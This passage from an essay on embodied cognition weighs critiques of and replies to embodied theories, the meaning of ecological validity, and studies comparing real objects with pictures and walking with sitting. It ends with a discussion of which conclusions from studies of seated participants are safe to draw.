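Goldinger and colleagues' argument is strong against theorists who want to replace the rest of cognitive psychology, but weaker against moderates. They call weakly embodied theories "completely plausible", and complain mainly that these are hard to tell apart from ordinary cognitive theories. Their method is also a thought exercise, so their failure to find an embodied explanation of memory scanning does not show that none exists. Most of their chosen results come from people responding to words, digits and pictures, so a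 critic of laboratory tasks could say that they picked results that favor the computer model.

*The poverty of the disembodiment of embodied cognition*, a reply on the Psychonomic Society's website, argues that critics of embodied cognition make a category error, because embodied cognition is about where thinking occurs and does not compete with models of how fast people scan a list. Blaming it for not explaining the wrapper would be like blaming neuroscience for the same failure. The reply also makes the fair point that most of cognitive science could not have predicted the woman's morning either.

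This defence gives up much of the rivalry with cognitive explanations that Andrew Wilson and Sabrina Golonka proposed. If the theory is only about location, it doesn't conflict with the computer model's account of memory scanning. The reply also cites evidence that people find it harder to recognise emotions when they are prevented from copying expressions, but the findings on facial paralysis suggest that copying is at most an aid to recognition.

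In *Embodied cognition: dimensions, domains and applications*, Mirko Farina (2021) counters that embodied research has produced solid results in fields including vision, robotics and sport psychology. He also argues that dividing the theories into mild and radical leaves out the most promising ones, such as Andy Clark's, and that Goldinger and colleagues have too narrow an idea of cognition.

The second point is fair, because Clark keeps representations, so a refutation of theories without them does not apply to his theory. The first and third do not answer the challenge from Goldinger and colleagues, which was about memory, concepts and language. Successes with robots and athletes do not explain how people remember a list. Broadening the meaning of "cognition" adds to the successes of embodied theories but leaves the same results unexplained.

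### What makes a setting natural?

Critics of laboratory work often say that it lacks "ecological validity". Egon Brunswik, who introduced the phrase in the 1940s, used it to mean how well a cue indicates something in the world, such as how reliably a larger image on the retina goes with a nearer object. Later psychologists used it instead to mean how closely an experiment resembles real life.

In *The bankruptcy of everyday memory* (1989), Mahzarin Banaji and Robert Crowder argued against judging memory studies by how lifelike their methods are. They said that natural settings often make it impossible to tell which of many factors caused a result, and asked readers to imagine physics without vacuums. If an artificial method gave results that generalised and a lifelike one did not, they preferred the artificial one. In 2020 Gijs Holleman and colleagues argued that the term "ecological validity"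 had become too vague to use, because "the real world" is not one place. They asked researchers to say which features of which situation they want to learn about.

The Delhi children illustrate the difficulty. A pretend market looks more like real life than a sheet of sums does, but the sums are more familiar to a girl who has spent years in classrooms and never sold anything. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that in their first pretend market the school children may have done badly partly because the setting was new or exciting.

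Whether a study on paper or screen shows how people think elsewhere depends partly on what changes when pictures or videos replace real objects and people. Michael Gomez, Rafal Skiba and Jacqueline Snow (2018) had people respond to one object while ignoring others beside it. Real objects distracted them more than pictures did, but not when the objects were out of reach or behind a transparent barrier. The possibility of taking hold of an object therefore affects attention, and a screen removes it. In a 2011 study by Kaitlin Laidlaw and colleagues, people in a waiting room looked less at a stranger sitting there than at a video of the same stranger. A study of gaze that uses only videos would miss the consequences of looking at someone who can look back.

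### Recording people as they move

Brain scanners once required people to keep still, but portable equipment has begun to change that. Simon Ladouce and colleagues (2019) recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people listened for occasional target sounds. The brain's response to the targets was smaller when people walked than when they stood. It shrank because people also had to process the changing view and the sensations of being in motion, not because of the walking itself. Measurements from seated people would therefore overstate how much attention is available to someone crossing a street.

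Other teams have worked with epilepsy patients who already have electrodes implanted deep in the brain. Matthias Stangl and colleagues (2021) had five of them walk around a room, and found that a slow rhythm in memory-related areas grew stronger near the walls. It also grew stronger when a patient sat and watched someone else walk near the walls. In 2025 Martin Seeber, Stangl and colleagues recorded patients as they walked a route and as they imagined walking it. The rhythm's pattern was similar enough in both conditions for a statistical model to estimate where on the route a patient was, or imagined being.

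These studies involve very few people, whose brains are affected by epilepsy, and they concern navigation, not problem solving. Within those limits, the walking study shows that sitting still changes a measurement that researchers had treated as general. But the results from imagining a route suggest that some of the brain activity that occurs during movement also occurs without it, as moderate embodied theories expect. So studying a motionless person can reveal something about a moving one, provided that someone has recorded both.

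### Which conclusions are safe

A study of people sitting still can show what is possible. If someone can add up journey times with closed eyes, people can do that sum without seeing or handling anything, and no result from a market or a kitchen could overturn this. Such a study can also refute a general theory, as Wason's puzzle does. If it compares two versions of a task that differ in one respect, it can show that this respect matters, though the size of the difference may not hold elsewhere.

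Claims that people can't do something are much less safe. A child may be able to divide at a market stall but not on paper, or the reverse. Percentages are also unsafe, because they depend on the problem, its wording and the tools available as much as on the people. A score can still be a good predictor, but researchers have to check it against the behaviour in question.

The least safe conclusion is that the body contributes nothing to reasoning because people can reason without moving. An experiment in which everyone sits still cannot detect what movement would have added. To measure that, researchers have to vary the movement and keep the information the same, as the experiments with puzzles and objects try to do. The market studies did not do this. Their sellers and pupils differed in practice, schooling and familiarity with the goods, so the studies cannot show how much, if anything,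 standing at the stall contributed.
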